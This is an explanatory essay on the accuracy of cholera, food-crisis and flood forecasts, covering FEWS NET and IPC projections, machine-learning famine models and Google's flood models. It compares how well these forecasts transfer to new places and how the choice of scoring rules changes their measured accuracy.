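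Cholera arrived in Haiti in October 2010, probably for the first time, so modellers had no data from earlier local outbreaks to fit. People catch the disease from contaminated water as well as from each other, so a cholera model adds an equation for the bacteria in the water. Modellers usually rely on studies from elsewhere for how long the bacteria survive, how many infected people have no symptoms and how quickly immunity fades. According to *Mathematical Models for Cholera Dynamics*, one early model of Haiti included a highly infectious and a less infectious form of the bacteria, and another gave reproduction numbers from 2.06 to 2.78 for different regions.

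*Spatio-Temporal Dynamics of Cholera during the First Year of the Epidemic* describes errors in the early projections for Haiti. A model published in March 2011 predicted 779,000 cases and 11,000 deaths by November of that year. Haiti recorded about 820,000 suspected cases and just under 10,000 deaths in the entire epidemic, which lasted until 2019. Another model predicted that the main peak would come in April 2011 in several departments (the country's largest administrative areas), but the peak had already occurred in December 2010. Studies that dated the peak correctly still overestimated cases in March and April, predicting tens of thousands.

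The peak had already passed when that model appeared, so a response to the projections can't explain why the model misplaced it. The paper points to the data, because every team had used case totals for whole departments, which hide the rise and fall of local outbreaks. The model behind the 779,000 figure also left out the spread of the disease from place to place. Adding up separate local outbreaks had misled the Ebola modellers in much the same way.

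With more local data, modellers could update their forecasts during an outbreak. After Hurricane Matthew struck in October 2016, a team combined rainfall forecasts with the latest case reports to project where cholera would spread, as described in *Near real-time forecasting for cholera decision making in Haiti after Hurricane Matthew*. The first projection put about 45% of the country's cases in two departments, Grande Anse and Sud. It also predicted a second peak in early December, mostly because heavy rain was forecast, so an error in the rainfall forecast would have directly affected the projected case numbers. Two weeks later the team reran the model with new rainfall forecasts.

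Eight years of local data were not enough to determine how Haiti's cholera epidemic would end. For *Achieving coordinated national immunity and cholera elimination in Haiti through vaccination*, several teams fitted models to the same weekly case reports, from October 2010 to January 2019, and simulated two-year vaccination campaigns. One model treated the whole country as a single population, while others divided it by area or simulated individual people. Haiti held no nationwide vaccination campaign, so vaccination on the simulated scale can't explain why it reported no confirmed cases from early 2019 until October 2022. Other control work, such as rapid-response teams that visited new patients' homes, may have contributed.

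Wheeler, Rosengart and colleagues (2024) re-examined three of these models in *Informing policy via dynamic models*. They assumed that models at every level of complexity are misspecified, and they obtained better fits by finding where each model departed from the data and changing it. The better fit to the 2010–2019 reports shows that the original teams could have got more out of their models. It is weaker evidence of how well the revised models would predict future cases, because the modellers revised them using the same reports and already knew that the cases had stopped.

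Cholera projections have also been too low. In July 2017, Nishiura, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2017), in *Transmission dynamics of cholera in Yemen, 2017*, estimated that Yemen's epidemic would total about 791,000 cases (range 700,000 to 914,000). They fitted logistic curves, which rise and then level off, to case counts corrected for late reporting and missed cases. By late December, Yemen had recorded about a million suspected cases. In the early Ebola models, growth could not slow until many people were immune, while a logistic curve has to level off. In both cases the long-range forecast depended largely on the assumed shape of the curve, and the early case counts were not enough to show that the shape was wrong.

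## Food-crisis forecasts across countries

Food-crisis forecasts can be tested against a longer record than epidemic models, which often have only one outbreak to be tested on. Several times a year since 2009, FEWS NET has classified current food security in many countries and projected it for the months ahead, so anyone can compare a projection with the assessment that followed. Researchers also use these assessments to train machine-learning models on many countries at once.

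### How analysts make a projection

FEWS NET's analysts work by livelihood zone, an area where people get their food and income in similar ways. In a method called scenario development, they classify the zone's current food security and then write down assumptions about the months ahead, such as rainfall and grain prices. They work out how these would affect households' income and then their food. According to guidance from FEWS NET (2018), they also consider how the people and organisations involved are likely to respond. Then they choose an IPC phase.

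In an invented herding zone, a household sells two goats a month, and each goat buys 50 kg of grain. Analysts expect poor rains to make grain a third more expensive and goats a third cheaper. Each goat will then buy 25 kg, so the same sales will bring in 50 kg a month instead of 100. If most families have large herds, they can make up the difference for a while by selling four goats a month, and the analysts might project phase 2. With the same rainfall forecast, the analysts might project phase 3 or 4 if most families lost their animals in last year's drought.

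FEWS NET publishes its projections in February, June and October, and each covers two four-month periods. The maps show the phase for the scenario that analysts consider most likely. Under FEWS NET's *Risk of Famine (IPC Phase 5)* (2025), a country faces a "risk of famine" if famine is not the most likely outcome but would be in a credible alternative scenario. A forecast score based only on the maps leaves out these warnings.

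The IPC makes its own projections on the same scale. Its analysts rely more on household surveys, while FEWS NET's analysts focus on forecasting the causes of hunger.

### How a machine-learning forecast works

The broadest machine-learning study so far is *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and partner institutions. It uses a table of past cases by district and month, and the outcome is whether the district was in IPC phase 3 or higher after three, six or nine months. The inputs include the past year's rainfall, weighted toward recent weeks and the growing season; food prices compared with their usual level; and counts of violent events, conflict deaths and people who have fled their homes. The last known IPC phase can also be an input.

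The team used gradient boosting for most of its analysis. This method builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Together, the trees give a probability of a crisis for each district and month.

The model gives a district a high probability if similar rows in the table preceded a crisis, whichever country those rows came from, and makes no calculation like the one about goats and grain. It therefore assumes that similar inputs lead to similar outcomes everywhere, unless some input distinguishes the countries.

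The model learns from IPC phases, so it predicts expert judgements, as Day (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a famine*. Those judgements guide more than six billion dollars of aid a year, according to *Inside the black box*, a study of whether IPC phases are comparable between countries. Dave English, an engineer at FEWS NET, told The Independent that some governments and agencies ask, "Why don't you just use AI for everything?" If software replaced the analysts, the model would have no new outcomes to learn from.

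### How often the analysts were right

Evaluators usually score a projection by checking whether its phase matches FEWS NET's own later assessment of the same place. Using this method, Backer and Billing (2021, *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*) found that 84% of projections for 25 countries from 2009 to 2020 were correct. Accuracy fell sharply as food insecurity got worse, and wrong projections more often overestimated hunger than underestimated it.

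*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024) covers 24 African countries and Yemen from 2016 onwards and finds an average accuracy of 78%. Countries where food crises are rare raise this average considerably. Accuracy was around 92% in Uganda, which is food secure most of the time, but 60% in South Sudan and 57% in Somalia.

The 2024 evaluation also scored three rules that need no analysts:

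| Forecast | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FEWS NET's projection | 78% |
| Same phase as in the last period | 76% |
| The worse of the last two periods | 74% |
| Same phase as in this season last year | 67% |

The second row is a persistence baseline, which FEWS NET beat by two percentage points. That margin can understate how useful the forecasts are, because overall accuracy doesn't show how many changes the analysts caught. Suppose 76 of 100 areas keep their phase and 24 change. The baseline gets the 76 right and misses every change. Analysts might get 66 of the stable areas and 12 of the changing ones right, for a total of 78. An aid agency would gain much more from the 12 correctly predicted changes than it would lose from the ten mistakes about stable areas.

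*How accurate is food security early warning?* (Choularton and Krishnamurthy, 2019) found that forecasts for Ethiopia from 2011 to mid-2017 were highly accurate overall, but results were mixed when an area moved from food security into crisis. Accuracy was lower in the north-east, which is often short of food, and dropped significantly during the 2015/16 El Niño. *Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions* (Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva, 2020) extended the work to the Greater Horn of Africa and found that projections of crisis transitions tended to be more accurate in areas where such transitions happen often, possibly because analysts there understand the causes better.

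In the summer of 2020, analysts projected phase 4 hunger in parts of Yemen and Sudan, where it did not occur, because they overestimated the effect of Covid-19. Backer and Billing connect the pattern of errors partly with variation in humanitarian aid, so some other apparent errors may have been correct warnings that brought in food and prevented the projected hunger.

### Two sets of projections for Somalia

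Somalia is one of the few countries where researchers have scored both systems. *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026) compares projections for Somali districts from 2017 to 2025 with later assessments by the same organisation.

| | FEWS NET | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Projection matched the later assessment | 61.8% | 64.5% |
| Projection was too high | 26.6% | 22.0% |
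| Projection was too low | 11.6% | 13.6% |
| Periods compared | 24 | 12 |
| Usual lead time | 4–8 months | 2–5 months |

The table does not show that the IPC is the better forecaster, because FEWS NET projected further ahead. The two also publish on different schedules, so the team had to match their projections to assessments differently. They compared a FEWS NET projection with an assessment of the first month it covered, and an IPC projection with an assessment of the month after it ended.

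In both systems, more than 90% of the wrong projections missed by a single phase. But agreement fell below 50% for phases 3 and 4, which matter most for aid. When either system projected phase 4, the later assessment was more often a lower phase than phase 4. The largest errors came towards the end of major droughts or just after them, when both systems tended to overestimate how long the crisis would last.

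FEWS NET and IPC assessments of current conditions in Somalia were nearly the same on average, at 2.26 and 2.28. Their projections differed more, especially for extreme hunger. In some southern and central districts, FEWS NET projected phase 4 or 5 for 20% to 30% of months and the IPC for 10% or fewer.

This difference affects when money arrives, because some agencies run anticipatory action schemes, which release funds before a crisis if a forecast crosses an agreed threshold. In Zimbabwe, the Red Cross movement set up a drought scheme in which a FEWS NET projection of phase 4 is the second of two triggers. When the US government suspended FEWS NET in 2025, agencies with such schemes had to consider using IPC projections instead. In Somalia, IPC projections would have crossed the same threshold much less often than FEWS NET ones. The switch would have produced no error message, because both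 systems use the same five phases.

A good projection does not guarantee a response either. A 2012 study by Hillbruner and Moloney, cited by Seyffer and colleagues, found that FEWS NET gave timely and accurate warnings before Somalia's 2011 famine, but that decision-makers did not act on them.

### Machine learning against a forecast of no change

Machefer and colleagues used input data from 80 countries, but their outcome data cover only 28 countries for FEWS NET phases and 49 for IPC phases, which include phases from the Cadre Harmonisé, the IPC's West African counterpart. They trained and tested separate models on each source. They tested each model on a four-month window, retrained it with that window's data added, and moved on to the next window, so the test data always came after the training data.

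The models forecast whether a district would be in phase 3 or above, whether it would be in phase 4 or above, and whether its situation would worsen into or within a crisis. Only the forecasts of phase 3 or above worked satisfactorily. The other two outcomes were too rare, occurring in fewer than 5% of cases in half of the test windows.

Many districts never move in or out of crisis, so repeating the last assessment always gives the right forecast for them. The team therefore also reported scores for only the districts that did change. The table shows these scores for forecasts three months ahead. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tabular data.

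| | Boosted trees | TabPFN | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, IPC phases | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| F1, FEWS NET phases | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Brier score, IPC phases | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Brier score, FEWS NET phases | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a crisis, 0 for none), so lower is better. Machefer and colleagues conclude that the models beat the persistence baseline, which is true on the Brier score. But the baseline can only forecast 0 or 1, so it scores 1 on each mistake, while a model that gives a crisis a probability of 0.4 scores only 0.36. On F1, which is calculated from yes-or-no warnings, the baseline was slightly ahead for FEWS NET phases.

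Even the restricted set consists mostly of months without change, because a district that has changed once may keep the same status for years. For IPC phases, the persistence baseline was right in 74% of these cases. The test therefore gives little evidence that a model can predict when a district will fall into crisis.

A study of Malawi suggests why simple forecasts are hard to beat. *Assessing the utility of machine learning for predicting food sufficiency* compares three machine-learning models with ordinary logistic regression on household survey data and finds similar accuracy. One possible reason it gives is that food crises keep hitting the same areas. This pattern also makes some high scores hard to interpret. In *Predicting Food-Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning* (Busker and colleagues, 2024), the model explained more than 60% of the variation in food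 security up to three months ahead. If food security varies more between districts than from season to season within them, a forecast of no change will also explain much of the variation.

A stricter test would count only new crises. *Fine-grained prediction of food insecurity using news streams* (2021) defines an outbreak as two consecutive periods in phase 3 or above after a period in phase 2 or below. Its models forecast the phase as a decimal number, and a warning requires a low value followed by two high ones, with cut-offs of 2.2 and 3.1 for the baseline model. Adding information from news articles improved the trade-off between precision and recall across countries. The study also converts FEWS NET's projections into outbreak warnings, so that the analysts' forecasts can be scored the same way as the models'.

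### Scores from country to country

Machefer and colleagues' boosted trees had a PR-AUC of 0.885 for IPC phases and 0.876 for FEWS NET phases across all countries combined. Scores for single countries ranged from 0.014 to 1.000 and rose with the share of cases in crisis, with a rank correlation above 0.92 for the IPC and of 0.56 for FEWS NET. Much of this relationship is expected because the PR-AUC of a model with no skill equals that share.

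| | Share of cases in crisis (no-skill value) | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, IPC | 0.907 | 0.963 |
| Afghanistan, FEWS NET | 0.293 | 0.404 |
| Nigeria, IPC | 0.092 | 0.429 |
| Nigeria, FEWS NET | 0.065 | 0.691 |
| Kenya, FEWS NET | 0.091 | 0.807 |
| Malawi, FEWS NET | 0.098 | 0.189 |

Afghanistan's 0.963 is high, but warnings issued at random would have scored about 0.907. The IPC's records there begin only in 2017, when crises were already frequent, while FEWS NET's go back to 2011. Machefer and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.963 and 0.404 to this difference in prevalence, which must explain most of it. Nigeria's 0.429, from over 11,000 test cases, is low but more than four times its no-skill value.

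Crisis prevalence does not explain all the variation in performance in the table. Crises were rarer in Nigeria's FEWS NET records than in its IPC records, yet the model performed much better on the FEWS NET records. Kenya and Malawi had nearly the same share of cases in crisis, but the PR-AUC was 0.807 in Kenya and 0.189 in Malawi. A ministry in Malawi that relied on the overall PR-AUC of 0.876 would greatly overestimate the model's performance there.

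The overall score is high partly because a few countries are almost always in crisis. Yemen accounts for nearly half of the crisis cases in the FEWS NET test data. A rule that always warned in Yemen and South Sudan, and never anywhere else, would catch 54% of the crises, and 96% of its warnings would be right. Its F1 would be 0.69, compared with 0.79 for the boosted trees. Writing this rule requires only a knowledge of the news, and it can't help decide which district of Malawi needs food.

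Several of the model's inputs describe whole countries, such as economic growth, the number of displaced people and the INFORM Risk Index, an annual rating of each country's risk of humanitarian crisis. These probably help the model recognise countries in chronic crisis. Some of this skill might carry over to a new country, because INFORM also rates countries without IPC phases, but it would mainly indicate roughly how severe food insecurity usually is there.

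Machefer and colleagues doubt that a single global model can work for countries with very different shares of crises, and suggest separate models for different groups. *Filling survey gaps in food security monitoring* (2026), which estimates food insecurity in Nigeria and Chad where surveys are missing, recommends a model for each country. In Nigeria, conditions vary greatly between regions and over time. In Chad, food insecurity is more uniform and persistently high, so a model given only the place and date captured most of the variation. Inputs beyond place and date contributed very different amounts in the two countries, even though they share a border.

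### Countries that the model has never seen

None of these scores measures how well the model forecasts in a country missing from its training data. Machefer and colleagues tested the model on later periods than they trained it on, but they did not withhold any country, so it could learn from Malawi's past before forecasting its future. At least 31 of the 80 countries in the dataset have no IPC phases. The model could produce forecasts for them from their rainfall and price data, but nobody could check those forecasts against IPC phases.

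A held-out-country test would come closer to this situation. Published tests of this kind are hard to find for food crises, so there is no good figure for how much accuracy a forecast loses in a new country. The nearest equivalent concerns child undernutrition, which changes more slowly. *Semiparametric Bayesian Density Estimation with Disparate Data Sources* (2013) describes a model that estimates how many children are undernourished in countries and years without surveys. The paper tests the model by withholding every survey from a tenth of the countries, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the withheld results. It repeats the test with different countries, including some with many surveys and some with few.

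The model did better than a version without covariates (additional facts about each country), so this information helped even where the model had no local surveys. But it did no better than three simpler models that each predicted one measure of undernutrition, so its more complex structure brought no gain in unseen countries. A food-crisis model would probably lose more accuracy in a new country, because undernutrition changes slowly, while a food-crisis forecast must also predict sudden changes. It would also lack the past phases that made the persistence baseline so hard to beat.

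### Conflict and sudden deterioration

The 2024 evaluation attributes most of the analysts' errors in South Sudan to violence, which breaks out quickly and with little warning. In the Horn of Africa, however, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that uncertainty about the weather mattered twice as much as conflict for FEWS NET's overall accuracy. In Somalia in late 2019, analysts expected the drought to continue, but rainfall was far above average and caused flash floods that drove many people from their homes.

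Machine-learning models have a further difficulty with conflict, which Machefer and colleagues showed by measuring each input's importance in two ways. The first, SHAP, divides a forecast among its inputs. If the model gives the average district a 30% probability of a crisis and one district 70%, SHAP might attribute 25 of the extra 40 points to food prices and 15 to rainfall. The second estimates cause and effect. For each district, the team compared months when an input was much worse than usual with the other months, adjusted for other influences, and calculated how much more likely a crisis was three months later.

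| Input | SHAP weight | Added chance of crisis, IPC (percentage points) | Added chance of crisis, FEWS NET (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food price level | 2.71 | none detected | no estimate possible |
| Low rainfall over the year | 1.63 | 1.9 | none detected |
| Sudden rise in food prices | 0.59 | 1.0 | none detected |
| Dry soil | 0.41 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Conflict events, ACLED database | 0.35 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
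| Conflict events, UCDP database | 0.16 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

The general level of food prices had the largest weight in the forecasts but no detectable effect on crisis risk. Conflict events had some of the smallest weights, although those recorded in the UCDP database had one of the largest effects. Prices that stay high for years help a model distinguish places that are often in crisis from places that rarely are. Fighting breaks out in few districts and few months, so it contributes little to the average forecast, even though it raises the risk where it happens.

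The causal estimates are small and fairly fragile. A hidden factor that made both fighting and crisis about 1.4 times as likely could account for all of the estimated 4.9-point effect of conflict. But the effect of conflict appeared in both sets of phases, while the effects of rainfall and price rises appeared only in the IPC phases.

A model's conflict data also cover only fighting that has already started. In Palestine, the SHAP weight of conflict rose by 79% in October 2023, when the war began. A forecast made in September had no input that could have reflected the war. Analysts can write down an assumption about a war that has not started, though an analyst might not have made a better forecast that September.

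Research on famine gives another reason why conflict is difficult, one that bears directly on transfer. In August 2026 the *Journal of Public Health Policy* published a group of papers on famine modelling. In Tufts University's *Predicting the Conditions That Create Famine* (2026), Paul Howe, one of the issue's editors, explains famine as a combination of pressure and a "hold". Pressure builds when a shock such as a drought or war cuts vulnerable people off from their usual food. The hold is whatever stops that pressure from easing, such as a blockade or insecurity that keeps aid out. In one paper's model of the 1998 famine in southern Sudan, the main causes were drought and counterinsurgency warfare, which created the pressure, and a ban on humanitarian flights, which was one of the holds.

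Two countries can thus have the same drought, prices and number of battles, and only the one that bans aid flights has a famine. This is a relationship shift for any model without an input for aid access, and Machefer and colleagues' inputs contain no direct measure of access. A government can also impose or lift such a ban within days, much faster than rainfall or prices can change a district's prospects.

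Researchers at Tufts are more hopeful about tracking a famine as it develops. According to Feinstein International Center's *Understanding famine trajectories could transform prevention efforts*, the path towards famine can become visible before deaths rise. Day's paper in the August collection tries this for Ayod County in South Sudan, where floods, fighting and cholera coincided in 2016 and 2017. Day drew a map of 21 factors, such as access to livestock and the state of markets, joined by 74 links with weights from −1 to +1. Day then changed some factors to match events in each period, which moved the others. The map showed conditions at their worst from March to June 2017, which agrees with a household survey in June. However, Day chose the factors and weights years afterwards, when the course of the crisis was known, and tested the method only on this county.

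Ayod also shows how uncertain the ground truth becomes in a conflict. The June survey found 29% of households in the most extreme category of hunger, but it covered only about 80 households. Another survey, in August, covered fewer than 60 and found 84% in phase 3. A third, in August and September, measured deaths, and more than half of the places it covered had received food aid in the previous two weeks. Its initial death rate was 2.03 per 10,000 people per day, just above the famine threshold of 2. The rate fell to 1.89 in the final report, which counted deaths over 126 days instead of 107. The IPC never classified Ayod as a famine, so a forecast of famine there would have counted as a false alarm.

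## Flood forecasts for rivers without gauges

River flow forecasts are easier to check than hunger forecasts because a gauge measures flow every day, and no analyst has to judge what happened. But only a few percent of the world's river basins have a gauge, and richer countries generally have much longer public records. Google publishes river forecasts for about 150 countries, including many places without gauges. These forecasts cover the hazard, not vulnerability, but they involve the same kind of transfer. Using a damage curve before a flood arrives also requires a forecast like this of the water's depth.

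### One model for all rivers

Hydrologists traditionally adjust a separate set of parameters for each river until the simulated flow matches the gauge, which is impossible without a gauge. Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts*, instead fitted a single neural network to 5,680 gauges at once. *Nature* published the work in 2024 as *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*. The forecast for a point on a river takes four steps:

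1. The system averages the daily weather over the basin, which is all the land that drains to that point. The inputs include rain, snow, temperature and sunlight for the past 365 days, and a weather forecast for the next seven.
2. It adds fixed facts about the basin, such as its size, elevation and soil.
3. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the past year one day at a time. It carries 256 numbers forward from each day to the next, and its fitted weights determine how much the day's weather changes them. Some of these numbers can come to behave like a store of snow or soil water, rising in winter and falling as the river swells in spring.
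4. A second LSTM starts from the resulting state and continues through the forecast week. It gives a range of probable flows for each day, per unit of basin area.

The model does not use recent gauge readings, so it can run anywhere with weather data and a map. This assumes that two basins with the same weather and the same recorded characteristics will have the same flow. If dam operators in one basin hold back water in a way the basin data don't capture, the result is a relationship shift.

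### The 2024 results

Nearing and colleagues divided the gauges at random into ten groups, fitted the model to nine and predicted the tenth, repeating this until they had predictions for every gauge. They also withheld the years they were predicting from the fitting data. They compared the results with the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a European system that simulates rivers with physical equations. GloFAS had an advantage in this comparison because its developers had calibrated it on 1,144 gauges, some of which were in the test.

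They scored floods by return period. A five-year flood is a flow that a river reaches about once in five years on average. F1 is easier to compare between places here than it was for food crises, because five-year floods are by definition about equally common on every river.

The Google model's nowcasts, or estimates of the current day's flow, had a higher F1 than GloFAS's at 70% of gauges for two-year floods, 60% for five-year floods and 49% for ten-year floods. Its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's nowcasts for floods with return periods of up to five years. But the model's average F1 for five-year floods ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the South West Pacific, so it was still often wrong.

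Withholding random groups of gauges is a fairly easy test of transfer, because a withheld gauge may have a neighbour on the same river in the training data. The team therefore ran three harder tests, withholding whole river systems, continents and each of 13 climate zones in turn. They reported the results only as graphs of how well the model fitted daily flow, without precision or recall for floods. When they withheld climate zones, GloFAS did about as well as the Google model on some measures. The published flood scores are therefore little evidence of how well the model would predict floods in a country whose climate is missing from the training data.

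The team also tested whether a user could tell in advance where the model would do well. A classifier that used only mapped facts about a basin predicted whether the model's F1 there would be above or below average, and it was right about 73% of the time. Basin size and dryness mattered most. Predicting which of the two systems would do better in a basin was much harder. A second classifier usually favoured the Google model, including in 68% of the basins where GloFAS was better.

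### Stricter rules for the same predictions

Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, rescored the published nowcasts for 5,065 basins. They objected to three of the original choices:

- Nearing and colleagues calculated flood thresholds separately for the observed flow and the modelled flow. Li and colleagues applied the observed threshold to both.
- A prediction originally counted as correct if the two series crossed their thresholds within two days of each other. Li and colleagues required the same day.
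- The original scores stopped at ten-year floods. Li and colleagues added 50-year and 100-year floods.

A hypothetical flood shows how much the first two rules matter. On one river, the five-year flood is 1,000 cubic metres per second, based on the gauge record. The model's flows are always 30% too low, so its own five-year flood is 700. The river peaks at 1,100 on 10 June, and the model peaks at 770 on 11 June. Neither series exceeds its threshold on any other day.

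| | Within two days | Same day |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds (1,000 and 700) | Hit | Miss and false alarm |
| Observed threshold for both (1,000) | Miss | Miss |

With separate thresholds and the same-day rule, a delay of one day counts as two errors. The flood on 10 June counts as a miss, which lowers recall, and the prediction for 11 June counts as a false alarm, which lowers precision.

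In the real data, the same-day rule alone cut the model's median F1 for five-year floods from about 0.42 to under 0.20. Rarer floods had too few events to score each basin separately (only about 260 basins had a 100-year flood on record), so Li and colleagues pooled the events across basins. The table shows the results under the original rules and with both stricter rules.

| | Recall, original rules | Recall, stricter rules | Precision, original rules | Precision, stricter rules |
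|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year floods | 34% | under 6% | 32% | 7% |
| 50-year floods | 21% | under 5% | 21% | 2% |
| 100-year floods | 14% | under 6% | 17% | 1% |

Li and colleagues report false positive rates above 90% for the Google model, meaning that more than 90% of its flood predictions were wrong, not that it predicted floods on 90% of normal days. The model still did better than GloFAS under both ways of setting thresholds. However, Li and colleagues argue that GloFAS is a weak benchmark, because locally calibrated models often outperform global ones and are what many flood agencies use. Some warning schemes don't use a global model. For example, the Mali Red Cross uses water levels measured upstream to predict floods downstream, according to *Assessing the riverine flood forecast skill of GloFAS and Google Flood Hub*.

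### The case for separate thresholds

Both sides took the actual floods from gauge records. They disagreed about what counts as a flood in the model's output.

On a river without a gauge, the true size of a five-year flood is unknown. A warning system can only compare today's simulated flow with the model's simulations of past years and issue a warning when it is unusually high. If the model is always 30% too low, its threshold is also 30% too low, so the warnings are still right. The same is roughly true of any error that ranks the floods correctly by size. Scoring a model with separate thresholds for simulated and observed flows therefore tests the warnings that people on such a river would receive.

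Li and colleagues accept that forecasters sometimes use separate thresholds to allow for bias, but not that this can replace a comparison with observed flows when judging real-world warnings. They give the example of a model that matches the river almost perfectly and is still scored as a false alarm. Suppose that in another year the invented river and the model both peak at 900, which is below the observed threshold of 1,000 but above the model's own threshold of 700. The original rule counts this as a false alarm, even though the simulation was perfect. That is the right score for a yes-or-no warning, because a system using the model's own threshold would have warned of a five-year flood that didn't happen.

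The observed threshold is better when somebody needs the actual flow. An engineer deciding whether a levee will hold needs to know whether 770 or 1,100 cubic metres per second is coming, and so does an analyst converting flow into water depth and then into damage. Google's flood maps may avoid part of this problem. *AI for Global Hydrologic Modeling & Inundation Mapping* (Gauch, slides, June 2026) lists a gauge percentile among the inputs to the neural network that estimates which places will flood. If that percentile comes from the model's own history, a constant bias would not affect it.

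The two-day rule is harder to defend. Li and colleagues point out that it is different from lead time, which is how far ahead a warning comes. A nowcast that shows a flood today when the water came two days ago is no use for an evacuation. But the same-day rule is very strict for daily data, because a flood predicted a few hours late can fall on the next day and count as a miss. A two-day tolerance may be reasonable on a large river that rises over a week, but not on a small one that rises overnight.

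The scores for the rarest floods also need caution. The average gauge record is about 27 years long, so most 100-year thresholds are extrapolated from smaller floods. If the model predicts a 100-year flood and a 60-year flood arrives, the prediction counts as a false alarm, although the warning would still have helped anyone who evacuated. Li and colleagues reply that magnitude matters for deciding whom to move first, and that some schemes, such as one in Zambia, use 20-year thresholds.

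Even so, their main conclusion doesn't depend on the disputed rules. Under Google's own rules, the model missed 66% of ten-year floods and 86% of 100-year floods, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper's claim of "reliability in predicting extreme riverine events". That claim compared the model with GloFAS, but a village deciding whether to evacuate needs to know how often the warnings are right.

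Nearing's team gave Li and colleagues comments on a draft, but Google does not appear to have published a reply.

### Version 2

In April 2026 Google released a paper on the second version of its model, by Cohen, Amira and colleagues, in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*. The new version has a different network design, which copes better with missing weather data, and many more training gauges. It also uses forecasts from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model. The team tested it on 1,223 basins from 2016 to 2023, using a measure called Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

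NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared differences between the observed flow and its average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the river's average flow scores 0.

Version 2's forecasts six days ahead were as good as version 1's nowcasts on rivers whose own past records were in the training data. On rivers whose records the team withheld, the gain was only one day. Withholding the records lowered version 2's nowcast NSE by a median of 0.12, or about 20%. This is the clearest published figure for how much accuracy the model loses on a river without a gauge, but it comes from a single set of withheld gauges, not from withheld continents or climate zones.

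The new network and the extra gauges together improved forecasts on rivers with local records, but not on rivers without them. On ungauged rivers, most of the improvement came from GraphCast's rainfall forecasts, which helped more than thousands of extra river records from other places. The comparison isn't exact, because the two versions' tests withheld gauges in different ways.

None of these scores counts missed floods or false alarms. Suppose a river flows at 100 cubic metres per second for 50 days, at 300 for 49 days and at 500 on one day, when it floods. A model that predicts 300 on the flood day and is exactly right on the other 99 days has an NSE of 0.96, although it missed the only flood.

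In the public review of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026), Dai Yamazaki, one of the two referees, wrote that NSE and the paper's other measures do not directly evaluate false alarms, missed events or peak flow. Yamazaki also asked whether some test rivers had local training data in version 2 but not in version 1, which would make the new design look better than it is. In the same review, Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz, hydrologists in Vienna, noted that the 2024 paper scored floods by return period and the new one did not.

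GraphCast makes this gap more important. Cohen and colleagues found that it improved the timing of the forecasts but reduced their variability, because AI weather models tend to smooth out extremes. Konold and Schulz warn that flood peaks could come out too low at the longest lead times, where the paper reports its largest gains. If the peaks shrank consistently, a separate threshold for each lead time could correct for this. By early November 2026, Google's team had not posted a reply to the reviews.

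### Using news reports as flood records

Gauges are little help with flash floods, which usually start within six hours of heavy rain and often happen far from any river. To train a model for them, Google needed a record of where and when they had occurred, but no global record existed. *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes one built from news articles in 80 languages. Google's language model Gemini separated reports of actual floods from warnings and policy stories. It then worked out each flood's date, turning phrases like "last Tuesday" into calendar dates, and its location, which the system matched to an area on a map.

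Groundsource is a dataset of 2.6 million floods in more than 150 countries since 2000. In a manual check, 60% of the entries had both the right place and the right time, and 82% were close enough to be useful, such as within a day of the reported peak. Groundsource also contained 85% to 100% of the severe floods recorded from 2020 to 2026 by the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), which the UN and the European Commission run. Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues (2026) report in *Groundsource* that a stricter earlier version had about 800,000 events and an estimated precision of 75%.

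These checks measure how many of the entries are real and how many severe floods the dataset includes, but not how many small floods it misses because no journalist wrote about them. Zlydenko and colleagues acknowledge biases towards recent years, populated areas and places with more news coverage. In *Dissecting Groundsource* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst rdjarbeng counted the entries in the public file and found that 22.3% were in Europe and 4.2% in Africa, which has more than a sixth of the world's people. About 65% of the entries dated from 2020 or later.

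The chance that a flood is recorded differs between countries. This measurement shift can distort both a model and its test scores. In a hypothetical city, 100 flash floods occur and newspapers report ten. Model A warns before eight of the reported floods and none of the others, while Model B warns before the same number of reported floods and 72 others. Both models detect 80% of the reported floods, even though Model B detects ten times as many floods overall.

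| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, scored against the news | 80% | 80% |
| Precision, scored against the news | 100% | 10% |
| True recall | 8% | 80% |
| True precision | 100% | 100% |

A much worse model can look better when it is scored against news reports of floods. Training a model on those reports has a similar effect. If inputs such as city density help the model identify places with little news coverage, it will underestimate how often those places flood and issue fewer warnings there.

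Google's flash-flood model is an LSTM that uses recent weather, a forecast and facts about the area to estimate the chance of a flood within 24 hours in squares 20 kilometres across. Zlydenko and Cohen (2026), in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*, report that the model performs as well in much of South America and South East Asia as in the richest countries. For comparison, they estimate that US National Weather Service flash-flood warnings, converted to the same squares and time windows, have a recall of 22% and a precision of 44%.

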